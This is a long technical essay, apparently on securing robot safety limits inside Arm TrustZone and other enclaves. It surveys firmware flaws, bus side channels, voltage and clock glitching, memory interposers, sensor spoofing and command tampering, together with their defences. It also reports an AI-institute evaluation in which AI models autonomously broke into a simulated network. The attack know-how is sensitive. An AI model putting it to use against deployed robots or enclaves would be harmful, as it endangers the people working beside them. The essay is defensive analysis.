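Larger processors have also had errors at the crossing between the normal and secure worlds. *CVE-2025-48507* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in Trusted Firmware-A, which ignored which world a request came from, so processors in the normal world could potentially access secure memory. If a robot kept its limit in that memory, an attacker might have been able to overwrite the limit without running any code in the secure world.

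### Leaks through shared hardware

The secure and normal worlds share the chip's internal connections as well as its processor. BUSted, an attack that researchers at the University of Minho published in 2024, exploits this on microcontrollers. When two parts of the chip need the memory bus at once, one has to wait. According to INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute, BUSted uses the side effects of these waits to get around the chip's memory protection. Code in the normal world can time the waits to work out when the secure world uses memory. If the secure code takes different steps depending on a secret, the pattern of its memory use reveals the secret.

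Computing's *Arm*, a news report, quotes one of the researchers, Sandro Pinto: "We can basically break all security isolation guarantees in Arm MCUs" (microcontrollers). That claim is too strong for a speed limit, because BUSted can observe the secure world but cannot write to it, and so cannot change the limit. Arm replied that it does not claim TrustZone prevents such leaks on these chips, and STMicroelectronics, which makes chips with Arm's designs, says the same of its own products.

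Leaks of this kind have become more precise. *M-Step* (Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) uses a timer to interrupt trusted code on a microcontroller after each instruction. It recovered complete RSA keys from an enclave by observing a single operation. *Load-Step* had done the same on larger processors, in 7.5 seconds. Because RSA keys are often used for signing, an attacker could use this method against an attestation key if the enclave signed with similarly vulnerable code.

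The usual remedy is to write code that takes the same steps and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. Arm's *Security Recommendations* (2026) warns that modern versions of Clang, a widely used compiler, can undo this when they optimise the program, so developers have to check the compiled code as well as the source. A manufacturer can also put the attestation key in a separate security chip, where it doesn't share a bus with Linux.

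Ordinary software errors can leak keys too. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45614* (2026) describes one in OP-TEE, which did not always check that a public key from the normal world was mathematically valid. An attacker who sent 30 to 40 specially made keys could reconstruct a private key held in the enclave. Each reply revealed the remainder when the private key is divided by some smaller number, and enough remainders determine the whole key. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. OP-TEE 4.11.0 fixes the error, but anyone who had already copied a key could still use it, so an affected manufacturer would also need to replace the keys.

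### Whether TrustZone itself is at fault

Longari and colleagues trace TrustZone's known flaws to the software around it, and Arm takes the same view of the stack problem. Ramalingam and colleagues write that "This is not a hardware vulnerability" and add that TrustZone needs both hardware and software to work. Most of the flaws that could alter a limit are likewise in the software.

There is at least one exception. NVD's *CVE-2021-35465* describes a flaw in some of Arm's microcontroller processors, including the Cortex-M33, and Arm lists it among that processor's known errors. If an interrupt arrives while the processor is restoring the secure world's floating-point registers, which hold fractional numbers, code in the normal world may be able to read or change some of the values. A speed check might keep the measured speed in one of these registers, so an attacker could in principle change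 it before the check compares it with the limit. This is arguably an error in particular processors rather than in the TrustZone architecture. The LLVM compiler project responded by inserting protective instructions into the compiled code, so manufacturers have to rebuild and reinstall their trusted software to benefit.

*Bao-Enclave* (2022) accepts that the flaws are mostly programming errors, but argues that they become critical because TrustZone gives software in the secure world such high privileges. The objection from Abela and colleagues to shared circuits holds for leaks such as BUSted. Longari and colleagues are more convincing about safety limits, though, because the flaws that could change a limit have mostly been in software.

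The danger to a robot's owner is the same whichever company made the mistake, but the remedy differs. A manufacturer can correct software with an update, or leave out code that the robot doesn't need, while a flaw in the hardware design might require a new chip. A buyer would do well to ask how much other code shares the secure world with the limit and how many years of updates the manufacturer promises. Owners cannot rely on public announcements to learn when an update is urgent, since phone manufacturers fixed ten of the 33 flaws described in *GlobalConfusion* without telling anyone.

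### AI attackers and cheaper proofs

Finding a flaw in trusted code used to take a skilled person weeks or months, which gave some protection to robots that nobody had a strong reason to attack. That protection is disappearing. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

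The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. The target was also a company network, not an enclave. Still, trusted software contains the same kinds of programming error as other software, so a model that can do original security research on ordinary software will probably be useful against trusted software too.

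AI also helps defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

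For a limit checker of a few hundred lines, the reduced effort needed for proofs matters more than the attackers' improved skill. Even a very capable AI can exploit only flaws that exist, and a proof can rule out memory errors for every possible input. The restriction on input size weakens a proof about a general-purpose library, but not one about a checker whose messages always have the same length.

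Such a proof was practical even before AI. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel that Cerdeira and colleagues count at about 19,000 lines, took 20 person-years. At that rate, a 300-line checker would take roughly four person-months. The comparison is crude because the effort also depends on what the code does. AI's larger contribution is making it easy to repeat the proof after every change and to extend it to the surrounding code.

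Attackers have the advantage in the code surrounding the checker. OP-TEE and the program that switches between the worlds come to about 210,000 lines in the same count, so a 300-line checker would be about 0.14% of the total. At seL4's rate, verifying all of it would take about 220 person-years. AI may reduce that greatly, but until someone verifies the code, an AI attacker can ignore the checker and search the other 99.86%. A manufacturer would do better to follow TRUST.IO and run no operating system kernel in the secure world, which leaves far less code to verify.

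Manufacturers can use the same AI models to search their own code for flaws before they sell a robot. They have the source code and can start earlier than an attacker. Once robots are in use, though, finding a flaw first helps only if the update reaches them before an attack does, and a robot that a factory keeps off the network may wait a long time for it.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. If it covers only the source code, a compiler can still introduce an error. A proof that assumes the processor behaves as documented would not have revealed the floating-point flaw in the Cortex-M33, so a robot with a fully verified checker would still have needed the update.

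## Whether enclave isolation withstands induced faults and physical access

Fault injection can make even a fully verified checker fail on a processor with no design flaw. The attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example through its voltage or clock, so that it skips or corrupts an instruction.

### How a fault leaves memory unprotected

Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Trust Power Management*, a survey of attacks that misuse a chip's own power controls, explain why such disturbances cause errors. A processor works in steps set by a clock, and each result has to be ready before the next tick:

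t_logic ≤ t_clock − t_store − t_setup

Here t_clock is the time between ticks, t_logic is the time the circuits need to work out the result, and the last two terms are short, fixed times that the storage cells need around each tick. Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, the storage cells need 2 and the circuits need 7. The result is ready with 1 nanosecond to spare. Circuits slow down when the voltage falls, and if they now need 9 nanoseconds, the processor may store a wrong value. The same error can occur at normal voltage if the clock ticks every 8 nanoseconds.

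A single fault during a speed check does little harm. It might let one excessive command through, but an arm that checks its joints 1,000 times a second repeats the check a millisecond later. An arm accelerating at 10 metres per second squared gains only 0.01 metres per second in that time.

Attackers look for faults with lasting effects, and start-up is a good time to cause one. During start-up, the trusted code on a TrustZone microcontroller writes the settings that divide memory and devices between the secure and normal worlds. If a fault makes the processor skip one of those instructions, part of the protection stays off until the next restart, and software in the normal world may be able to overwrite a speed limit that should be out of its reach.

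### Faults caused by software

Attackers can induce some faults without physical access, and these are the most worrying for a networked robot. Processors save energy by lowering their clock speed and voltage when there is little to do. The operating system usually picks from pairs of values that the manufacturer has approved, but on some chips, software with administrator rights can set the two separately and cause faults by combining a fast clock with a low voltage. Trusted and untrusted code share the same regulators, so these faults can affect trusted code too.

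*CLKscrew* (2017) introduced this kind of attack on ordinary Android devices with Arm processors, using a malicious kernel driver. According to Le Gonidec and colleagues, the researchers extracted secret keys from TrustZone on a Qualcomm phone chip. They also caused a fault in a signature check, so that the secure world loaded an app they had signed themselves. VoltJockey later achieved both results by lowering the voltage instead of speeding up the clock. Loading an app threatens a robot's speed limit more than extracting keys does, because it puts the attacker's code in the secure world.

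*A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) describes Plundervolt, a similar attack on Intel's SGX in which privileged software briefly lowers the voltage while an enclave is calculating. The attack extracted keys and also made correct enclave code access memory outside its bounds. Programs often multiply to work out where an item in a list is stored, so a wrong product can send a write to the wrong place. *V0LTpwn* (2019) also altered the results of calculations inside SGX enclaves.

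These faults are hard to aim, however. On the Qualcomm chip, the researchers could place a fault within a window of 65,000 clock cycles. On the Intel processors, more than 500,000 instructions ran between two voltage changes, so the attackers relied on instructions that fail more easily, such as multiplications. A limit check of 36 comparisons probably takes no more than a few hundred cycles and needs no multiplication. The long signature check that decides which code may run is a much easier target.

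Intel responded with a firmware update that stops software from controlling the voltage while SGX is enabled. An enclave's owner can use attestation to confirm that a machine has the update. Researchers then considered such attacks on Intel processors impossible, until *PMFault* (2023) showed how to mount them through the management interfaces of servers. Arm advises chip makers not to give the kernel direct and independent control of clock and voltage, and to have trusted firmware check each request to change them. Le Gonidec and colleagues knew of no public document in which a maker of TrustZone chips confirmed following this advice.

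Whether a robot is exposed to this kind of attack depends on its chip. Many robots run Linux on processors much like those in phones, and Linux normally adjusts the processor's clock speed to save energy. But not every chip lets the operating system control the clock and voltage regulators directly, and manufacturers often leave the details undocumented. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a robot's processor. A buyer could ask whether Linux can set the clock and voltage separately or can only request pairs that trusted firmware has approved.

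Le Gonidec and colleagues consider a ban on software control unsustainable because it wastes energy. They cite a study in which running slightly below the approved voltages improved efficiency by 11%. This waste matters less in a robot than in a phone, since a robot's motors usually use far more power than its processor. The ban also doesn't prevent every attack. Some chips combine a processor with programmable logic, and researchers have used that logic to lower the voltage of the whole chip. They have not yet attacked an enclave this way, but they made the processor skip instructions, which the other software attacks had not done.

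A processor with its own power and clock avoids much of the problem. NVIDIA's safety island on the Orin chip has both, so Linux on the main cores has no obvious way to disturb it. Trusted code can also do its work twice and compare the results. This added about 34% to the running time of one encryption routine, but a limit check is so short that the extra time would hardly matter.

Software can cause a different kind of fault in external memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* reports that researchers used such flips to access TrustZone's secure memory and extract RSA keys.

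One flipped bit could make an arm dangerous. If the enclave stores a limit of 630 millimetres per second as a whole number, flipping the bit worth 1,024 raises it to 1,654. In the earlier example of a 10 kg effective mass hitting a chest, the force would rise from 280 to about 740 newtons. An attacker cannot freely choose which bit flips, and the survey considers Rowhammer relatively easy to prevent. Storing a second copy of the limit with every bit inverted would reveal a single flip.

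### Glitching the microcontrollers used for CyFence and Janus

An attacker who can open the robot can time a fault much more precisely. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) used this precision against TrustZone on two kinds of microcontroller from NXP, one from Atmel, and STMicroelectronics' STM32L5, the family on which Longari and colleagues timed both CyFence and Janus.

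The researchers disturbed the supply voltage at several precisely chosen moments during one start-up. They needed physical access, minor changes to the board such as attached wires, and some knowledge of the program on the chip. They built their equipment from low-cost parts, whereas a laser setup for fault injection costs about $100,000.

The NXP chips were the best protected. Arm's unit divides the addresses between the secure and non-secure worlds, and a second unit, added by NXP, checks each access again. NXP also duplicates the setting that switches on the second unit, and the hardware compares the two copies, so it detects an attack that skips only one write. To gain access to the protected memory, the researchers had to defeat all three protections and also keep the processor from leaving the secure state.

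Each extra fault made success much rarer. The first fault worked in 45% of attempts, the first two together in 2.5%, the first three in 0.23%, and all four in 0.0003%, or 3 in a million. But a million attempts took a day and a half, so the full attack succeeded about twice a day. After a success, ordinary firmware could read and write secure memory and control the devices reserved for the secure world.

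Attacking the STM32L5 took only three faults. Finding the right timing took 47 hours, after which 0.34% of attempts (about 1 in 294) succeeded. If each attempt takes as long as on the NXP chip, the attack should succeed roughly every 40 seconds.

An attacker may also have to search for the right timing for the fault only once. Manufacturers publish example code for setting up TrustZone and encourage customers to use it, so attackers can find the timing on a chip they have bought and reuse it on any robot that starts up in the same way.

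Saß and colleagues attacked the manufacturers' example programs, not a working robot. An attacker would need their own software in the normal world to use the opened memory, and would have to repeat the attack after every restart. The result is still serious for Janus, because someone who had already compromised the motor controller could use the attack to change the alarm threshold or take over the sensors that the trusted code had reserved for itself.

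Saß and colleagues propose that the trusted code pause for a random time before each critical write, so that the attacker cannot predict when to induce the fault. With pauses of 0 to 9 clock cycles before two of the writes, the attacker is 100 times less likely to hit both. On the STM32L5, that would lengthen the attack from 40 seconds to about an hour. Manufacturers can add the pauses in a software update, but the delay will not stop a determined attacker who has the robot on a workbench. On-chip voltage regulators that smooth out the disturbance would protect the chip better, but they can only be built into new chips.

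In an October 2023 bulletin, STMicroelectronics told customers not to consider any STM32 chip resistant to physical attacks unless its certificate specifically covers them. *STM32L5* advertises a Level 2 certificate under the PSA scheme, but the company warns in the bulletin that a PSA certificate may not be enough on its own, so buyers have to check what it covers. The chip also offers tamper detection, intended for payment terminals. A robot maker could use it to keep the motors off after someone opens the case, until a technician has inspected the robot.

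### Implants and pulses on real robot hardware

A glitching device can be used outside a laboratory. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, consider an attacker who intercepts a drone's flight controller on its way to the customer and hides a small circuit board inside the housing. The board draws power from the controller and disturbs the voltage at a chosen moment. An owner who never opens the sealed case would not find it. Such an implant could also repeat a start-up attack every time the robot is switched on.

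The researchers tested the faults on a development board running failsafe code from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. This code makes a drone land or return home when its battery runs low or it loses its radio signal. They report that well-timed faults can suppress or alter these responses. They did not build the implant, and their test was easier than a real attack because they had simplified the program, which also signalled to the equipment when to inject a fault.

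Larger processors have similar weaknesses at start-up. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes an attack by the security company NCC Group on a MediaTek chip with the same type of processor core as many phones. In 15% to 23% of attempts, a voltage glitch made the chip skip a signature check and run unauthorised code at the highest privilege level. An attacker could use the same method to get past secure boot on a robot with such a chip and replace the checker.

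NVIDIA's Jetson computers run the AI models on many robots. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) is a case study of the chip in an older model, the Jetson TX2. In *FATCAT* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues attacked two current models, the Orin Nano and the AGX Thor, with electromagnetic pulses from a small coil. They had to remove the heatsink but needed no access to the software. The pulses corrupted data moving to or from memory while the computer kept running.

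In one experiment, Horvath and colleagues induced faults in an Orin Nano running a model that controlled a real six-joint arm. The faults made the arm lunge, and twice it made a pinching motion at one of the researchers. Most of the work used laboratory equipment, but they confirmed that a setup costing under $1,000 also caused faults on the Orin Nano. A fault that occurred while a model was loading could last until someone reloaded the model. The file on disk remained unchanged, so checking its signature would not have revealed the problem.

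These faults hit the AI planner, not an enclave. They are a good argument for an independent speed limit, because a checker on another chip would have slowed the lunge whatever its cause. A checker on the same chip is a less certain defence, since a pulse might corrupt its data too.

### Devices on the memory bus

A third family of attacks uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a computer's memory and its processor. Server processors encrypt an enclave's memory so that anyone who taps this connection sees only scrambled data. But on current servers, the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can gradually work out which encrypted text stands for which value.

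Three groups of results became public in autumn 2025. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* for WireTap, on Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *Poster*) for TEE.fail, and on KU Leuven and Intel (2025) for Battering RAM.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the device does | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads only | Under $1,000 | Copied an attestation key from Intel's SGX |
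| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Reads only | Under $1,000 | Copied attestation keys from Intel servers and signing keys from AMD servers |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Reads and writes | Under €50 | Read and changed any memory protected by SGX |

Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Because their device could watch only one of the server's many memory channels, they also had to modify its operating system. They could then use the key they copied to sign false attestations. On a robot, false attestations would hide the fact that a checker had been disabled, but an attacker would still need another way to disable it.

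Battering RAM is more dangerous to a stored limit. The Hacker News (2025) explains that the device behaves normally until a switch is flipped, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay it by putting back an older encrypted value. Suppose a robot had a limit of 1.5 metres per second yesterday, when it worked in an empty cage, and has a limit of 0.63 today because people work beside it. An attacker who recorded yesterday's encrypted value could restore it without decrypting it.

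To prevent this, the hardware has to detect when data in memory has been altered (integrity) or replaced with an older copy (freshness). Wilke argues in a dissertation that chip makers have left out both protections, and that brief physical access to the memory modules can be enough to exploit their absence. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier enclaves for ordinary PCs had stronger protection, which Intel gave up to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

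Intel states that its memory encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access, and that it does not plan to register the problem as a vulnerability. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as extra protection against redirected addresses. Intel maintains that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.

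Nobody appears to have published a successor to these devices in 2026. The poster by Chuang and colleagues describes the 2025 TEE.fail device and predicts that the attack will keep working because Intel cannot update the encryption engine on existing chips. Some users now check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors they know are in safe places. These precautions do not help with a household robot, because the possible attacker lives in the same building.

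### Keeping the limit inside the chip

Interposer attacks tap the external memory bus. A typical microcontroller has its program and working memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so a speed limit never travels over such a bus. CyFence and Janus, as Longari and colleagues ran them, are therefore not exposed to interposer attacks, although glitching can still defeat the isolation.

A robot computer that keeps its limits in external memory may be exposed to physical tampering. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* points out that TrustZone, unlike SGX, has no built-in memory encryption. If the chip maker has not added encryption, someone who could write to the memory bus could change a limit directly. Horvath and colleagues report that the Jetson Orin and Thor encrypt their memory but by default do not protect its integrity. An attacker would struggle to write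 a particular new limit on these devices but might corrupt the old one or replay an earlier value.

The server devices plug into the slot that holds a memory module, so they would not fit most robot computers. Computers like the Jetson usually have memory chips soldered to the board. Tapping the soldered connections takes more skill, and nobody seems to have shown it on a robot. The pulses that Horvath and colleagues used are the closest demonstrated equivalent, and they needed no tap.

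Designers can avoid the question by keeping the limits on the chip. The 36 bounds in the basic checker for a six-joint arm fit in 144 bytes, far less than the internal memory of many large processors. The checker's code has to be on the chip too, or an attacker could change the instructions that compare the speed with the limit. Intel dropped the stronger protection because it needed to cover a terabyte of memory, and that reason does not apply to anything this small.

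### Whether physical attacks should count

Chip makers and their critics disagree about whether an enclave has failed if it cannot withstand someone who opens the machine. Intel and AMD say it has not, and Intel points out that it published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. STMicroelectronics adds that a physical attack affects only the few devices an attacker can reach, while a remote attack may affect every device.

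Critics judge enclaves by how people use them. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes their purpose as reducing the trust that users must place in remote servers they do not control. The operator of such a server can always open it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that the attacks need physical access but replies that enclaves were supposed to guard against exactly that threat. Chuang and colleagues blame a mismatch between design and use. The makers designed server enclaves for data centres with guarded doors, while some customers bought them to avoid having to trust whoever controlled physical access to the servers.

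Both sides have a point about servers, but a robot in its owner's home is different. A cloud customer mostly wants to keep data secret, and an unbreached enclave does that. A robot's dangerous parts are its motors, which are outside every enclave. Someone with a screwdriver could disconnect them from the protected controller and connect them to another one. This takes some skill, because the new controller must read the joint sensors and keep the arm balanced against gravity, but it is ordinary robot engineering. The same method works equally well against a safety controller or a signed gateway.

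Resistance to glitching makes little difference when an owner simply wants more speed. A manufacturer would do better to put the checker inside the motor drive, next to the electronics that supply the current, than to spend heavily on a hardened chip and leave the motor connectors exposed. The owner would then have to replace the whole drive to get around the limits.

Resistance to these attacks matters more when the person who opens the robot is not the person at risk, since a landlord, rental company or previous owner might tamper with a machine that someone else will stand beside. A technician who knows the model can see new wiring, but a glitch leaves no trace in the stored software, and a robot with a copied attestation key could keep reporting that its limits are in force. Tamper detection and an inspection at each change of owner would help, though neither would stop an owner from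 tampering.

Physical attacks can also spread beyond one robot if robots share secrets. An attacker can buy one robot, take it apart at leisure and extract its keys. If every unit has the same key, as the Unitree G1 did for Bluetooth, the attacker can then use it against other people's robots from a distance. An attacker can also practise causing faults through power management on their own robot, then send malware to the others. Giving every robot its own keys removes the first danger, and taking control of the regulators away from Linux removes most of the second.

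Of the protections discussed so far, only the mechanical ones still work after someone rewires the motors. Even with them, a higher supply voltage could make an arm move faster than its designers intended.

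## Whether correct limits prevent harm

A limit can fail to protect people even when it is correct and nobody has broken into the enclave. The enclave may compare the limit with a false reading, or other software may change a command after the enclave has approved it. Some tasks are also dangerous at any speed and with very little force.

### A correct limit with a false position

To enforce a range limit, a checker compares the robot's estimated position with a stored boundary. Outdoors, that estimate usually depends on satellite positioning, and an attacker with a radio transmitter can imitate the satellites' signals, which is known as spoofing. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that spoofing interfered with a mission of US border protection drones near Mexico. The resulting position error can be as large as the limit itself. In tests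 of *SpecGuard* (2024), a system that helps vehicles recover from false sensor data, the researchers shifted the vehicles' satellite position readings by 1 to 50 metres, and one of the system's rules was to stay inside a 50-metre geofence.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested what a false position does to a correct limit. They flew a four-rotor drone around a square path whose corners were 2.8 metres from the centre in each direction. A safety filter was supposed to keep the drone inside a zone that extended 3 metres each way. Let h be the distance to the boundary. Every 0.05 seconds, the filter adjusts the command, if necessary, so that

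h_next ≥ (1 − γ)h

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, a drone 1 metre from the boundary may cover 10 centimetres of that distance in one step, which is 2 metres per second. At 10 centimetres from the boundary it may move at only 0.2 metres per second. The drone therefore slows down as it approaches the boundary and should never cross it, provided that h is right.

The researchers then falsified the reading of the drone's position along one axis, while keeping the stored limit at 3 metres. The drone left its zone in three of the four tests: when the reading stuck at 2.5 metres, when it was a quarter of the true value, and when it was 1.5 metres too high. The drone stayed inside when the reading contained random noise. With the reading at a quarter of its true value, a drone 4 metres from the centre appears to be only 1 metre away, which is 2 metres inside the limit.

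Tan and colleagues also built a filter that does not rely on any single reading. The drone supplies eight measurements, two copies each of its position and speed along both axes. The filter leaves out each measurement in turn and checks whether the other seven fit the drone's recent commands and a simple model of its motion, allowing for a known amount of noise. Each set that fits gives a possible position, and the filter permits only commands that are safe for all of these positions. If there are none, it commands the drone to stop moving.

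This filter restored safety in the tests. When the false reading was 1.5 metres too high, it was as consistent with the drone's speed as the true reading, so the filter could not identify the false one. It kept both possible positions inside the zone, so the drone turned back early on one side.

The method tolerates one false measurement out of eight. In these flights, both copies came from the same flight controller, and the researchers altered one in software. A real transmitter would probably mislead two satellite receivers on the same drone in the same way, so the copies would agree on the wrong position. A second sensor of a different kind is a better check. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) recommends storing critical flight parameters in an enclave and combining satellite positions with motion sensors and cameras.

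A patient attacker can still exploit the errors that such a comparison has to allow for. A motion sensor measures acceleration, and the robot adds up the readings twice to get a position, so a constant acceleration error b becomes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes 18 metres in a minute. A false satellite position that drifts equally slowly may look like ordinary sensor error. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports the same difficulty in real spoofing data from aerial and ground vehicles, where the signals looked more normal as the attacks became stealthier. A fence would avoid the problem for a lawnmower because it does not depend on satellites.

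### Wrong settings for the load, tool and joints

An indoor arm gets its position from sensors in its joints, so satellite spoofing does not affect it, but its limits depend on settings that someone has entered. *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, a chapter of Universal Robots' manual, explains that the speed limit applies at the elbow, at the flange that holds the tool, and at the user-defined tool position. Suppose an arm is turning about its base, and the declared tool tip, 0.9 metres away, is moving at the limit of 0.63 metres per second. If the real tool is 0.3 metres longer than declared, its tip moves at 0.84 metres per second.

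The manual also gives positions and speeds relative to the robot's base. An arm that stays within a limit of 0.63 metres per second could therefore hit someone at 1.63 metres per second if it is mounted on a cart moving at 1 metre per second. A manufacturer that puts such an arm on wheels needs a limit on the combined speed.

According to Universal Robots' *How to change payload and center of gravity settings using URScript* (2019), the company's arms use the load's declared mass and centre of gravity to control the joint motors, and wrong values can also lead to unsafe operation. The company's list of error codes, *C283 Safety system*, gives checking these settings as the first remedy when a joint exceeds its safety speed limit.

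A wrong value for the load's mass can also cause a dangerous force to be underestimated. An arm without a force sensor can estimate contact force from the difference between the torque its motors supply and the torque needed to hold up the arm and its declared load. Suppose the arm carries an undeclared 5 kg, which weighs 49 newtons. If it presses down on someone with 189 newtons, the estimate leaves out the undeclared weight and comes out at 140, so a limit of 140 newtons would not stop the arm.

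The extra mass also increases the force of a collision. In the earlier example, an arm with a 2 kg load hit a chest with 280 newtons at its speed limit. With a 7 kg load, the same formula gives about 330 newtons at the same speed.

Joint sensors need calibration data to convert raw signals into angles. An industrial arm's controller typically copies this data from the sensing equipment at start-up and then uses its own copy, which an attacker may be able to change. An error of 10 degrees at the shoulder puts the tool of a one-metre arm about 17 centimetres from its calculated position. If the altered data halves the measured speed, the arm can move at twice its speed limit.

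Calibration data and tool dimensions therefore need the same protection as the limits. Protecting the declared load this way is less practical because the load changes whenever the arm picks something up. The trusted code could instead check the declared mass by holding the load still for a moment and measuring the torque. To check calibration, the arm could touch a fixed point at start-up, or a second sensor could measure the joint on the other side of its gearbox.

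### Getting sensor readings to the checker

Assigning a sensor to the secure world keeps ordinary software from changing its readings. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) argues that this protection is fragile because it depends on trusted drivers and correct settings. It cites NXP chips on which insecure controller settings let software in the normal world bypass TrustZone's memory protection. It also cites research in which false commands changed the operating modes and sampling rates of a drone's sensors.

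The paper's own design removes the driver from the data path. Trusted software sets up the sensor once and then flips a switch that nothing can reverse until the next restart. From then on, only a fixed circuit can communicate with the sensor. The circuit encrypts each reading and attaches a sequence number and an authentication tag, a code that only someone with the secret key can produce. The reading can then pass through untrusted memory. A special processor instruction releases it only if the tag is valid and the sequence number is higher than the last one.

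Noori and Shepherd built a system for encrypting sensor readings, using a reconfigurable chip with an accelerometer attached. A protected reading took 51.9 microseconds to arrive, of which encryption and decryption took only 0.3. The sensor's slow connection accounted for most of the rest. Estimated power consumption rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts, which would be significant for a small battery-powered sensor but not for a robot arm.

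The tag proves that a reading came from the circuit unaltered, but not that the reading is true. Noori and Shepherd exclude attacks on the sensor and on the physical quantity it measures. Tan and colleagues note that sound can alter a motion sensor's readings, and the circuit would encrypt the false values. A robot therefore still needs to compare different kinds of sensor.

### A surgical robot and commands changed after the check

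In one experiment, a robot moved dangerously even though its readings and limits were correct. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied the RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a console. Its control software ran under Linux and compared each motor command with preset limits before sending it to the boards that drive the motors. The boards did not check the commands again.

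The researchers assumed that an attacker had already installed malware on the control computer. The malware needed only an ordinary user's rights, and it changed commands after the software had checked them but before they reached the boards. The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and in a few cases the jump broke the cables that move them. During an operation, such a jump could tear a patient's tissue.

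The robot also had a separate safety controller that operated the brakes, but this controller relied on a regular signal from the control software. The software checked commands and stopped sending the signal when it found an unsafe one. Because the malware made its changes after this check, the signal continued until the arm had already jumped. A separate controller needs its own measurements of the robot's movement to avoid this weakness.

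Alemzadeh and colleagues built a detector that uses a model of the arm to predict whether each command would make the tool jump by more than a millimetre within one or two milliseconds. The table compares the detector with the robot's own checks in simulated attacks.

| What the malware changed | Simulated runs | Harmful cases caught by the detector | Harmful cases caught by the robot's own checks | False alarms, detector | False alarms, robot's own checks |
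|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | 1,361 | 99.8% | 81.0% | 11.8% | 4.6% |
| Surgeon's inputs | 1,925 | 89.8% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 7.7% |

The detector catches far more attacks, and its overall accuracy averaged 90%. But its false alarms would be a serious problem in an operating theatre, where an unexpected stop can also harm the patient.

Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend placing the check as late as possible, just before the motors, so that an attacker would have to compromise the hardware controllers to bypass it. On the RAVEN II, the last suitable place is a small microcontroller that may be too slow to run their model of the arm but could probably check against fixed limits.

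An enclave should write to the motor drives itself. If it passes approved commands back to Linux for delivery, malware in Linux can alter them, as malware did on the RAVEN II. Assigning the drives to the secure world, as TRUST.IO does, blocks direct writes from Linux, but there may be other routes. A drive may have its own service port, and other devices on a chip can sometimes write to memory without going through the processor. Noori and Shepherd note that the memory protection on their processor does not check such accesses.

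### Why a checksum does not identify the sender

In many factories, the safety controller and the motor drives are separate devices that exchange messages over a network. Safety protocols such as PROFIsafe and CIP Safety protect these messages against faults. Each message carries a checksum, and the devices also check for messages that arrive late or out of order. If electrical noise scrambles a message at random, a 32-bit checksum misses the error about once in 4.3 billion cases.

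An attacker can get past this checksum too, as the IOActive researcher did with the one on the Universal Robots safety file. A toy checksum might add up the digits of a number and keep only the last digit of the total, so a speed of 630 gives 9. An attacker who changes the speed to 1,630 sends the matching checksum, 0, and the message passes. Real checksums are more complicated, but the attacker can calculate them the same way the sender does.

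An authentication code prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. If the code also covers a sequence number, an attacker cannot record a valid message and resend it later. CIP Security, an extension for industrial networks, lets devices authenticate each other and detect altered messages.

Where the key is stored matters as much as the authentication code itself. The malware on the RAVEN II ran inside the control software, so if that software had held the key, the altered commands could have received valid codes. The enclave should check each command and calculate its code in one operation, so that Linux cannot change the command in between. The motor drive must reject every command without a valid code, including those sent through its service port.

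### Dangerous tasks within the limits

A slow, gentle robot can still hurt someone with a blade, even if its sensor readings are true and the path to its motors is protected. A force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, is harmless when spread over 4 square centimetres of rounded plastic. A blade that concentrates the same force on 1 square millimetre exerts 400 times the pressure. Universal Robots warns that its safety system does not protect the tool or monitor whether the tool works, and its *UR30 User Manual* says that the safety settings must follow a risk assessment of the whole application.

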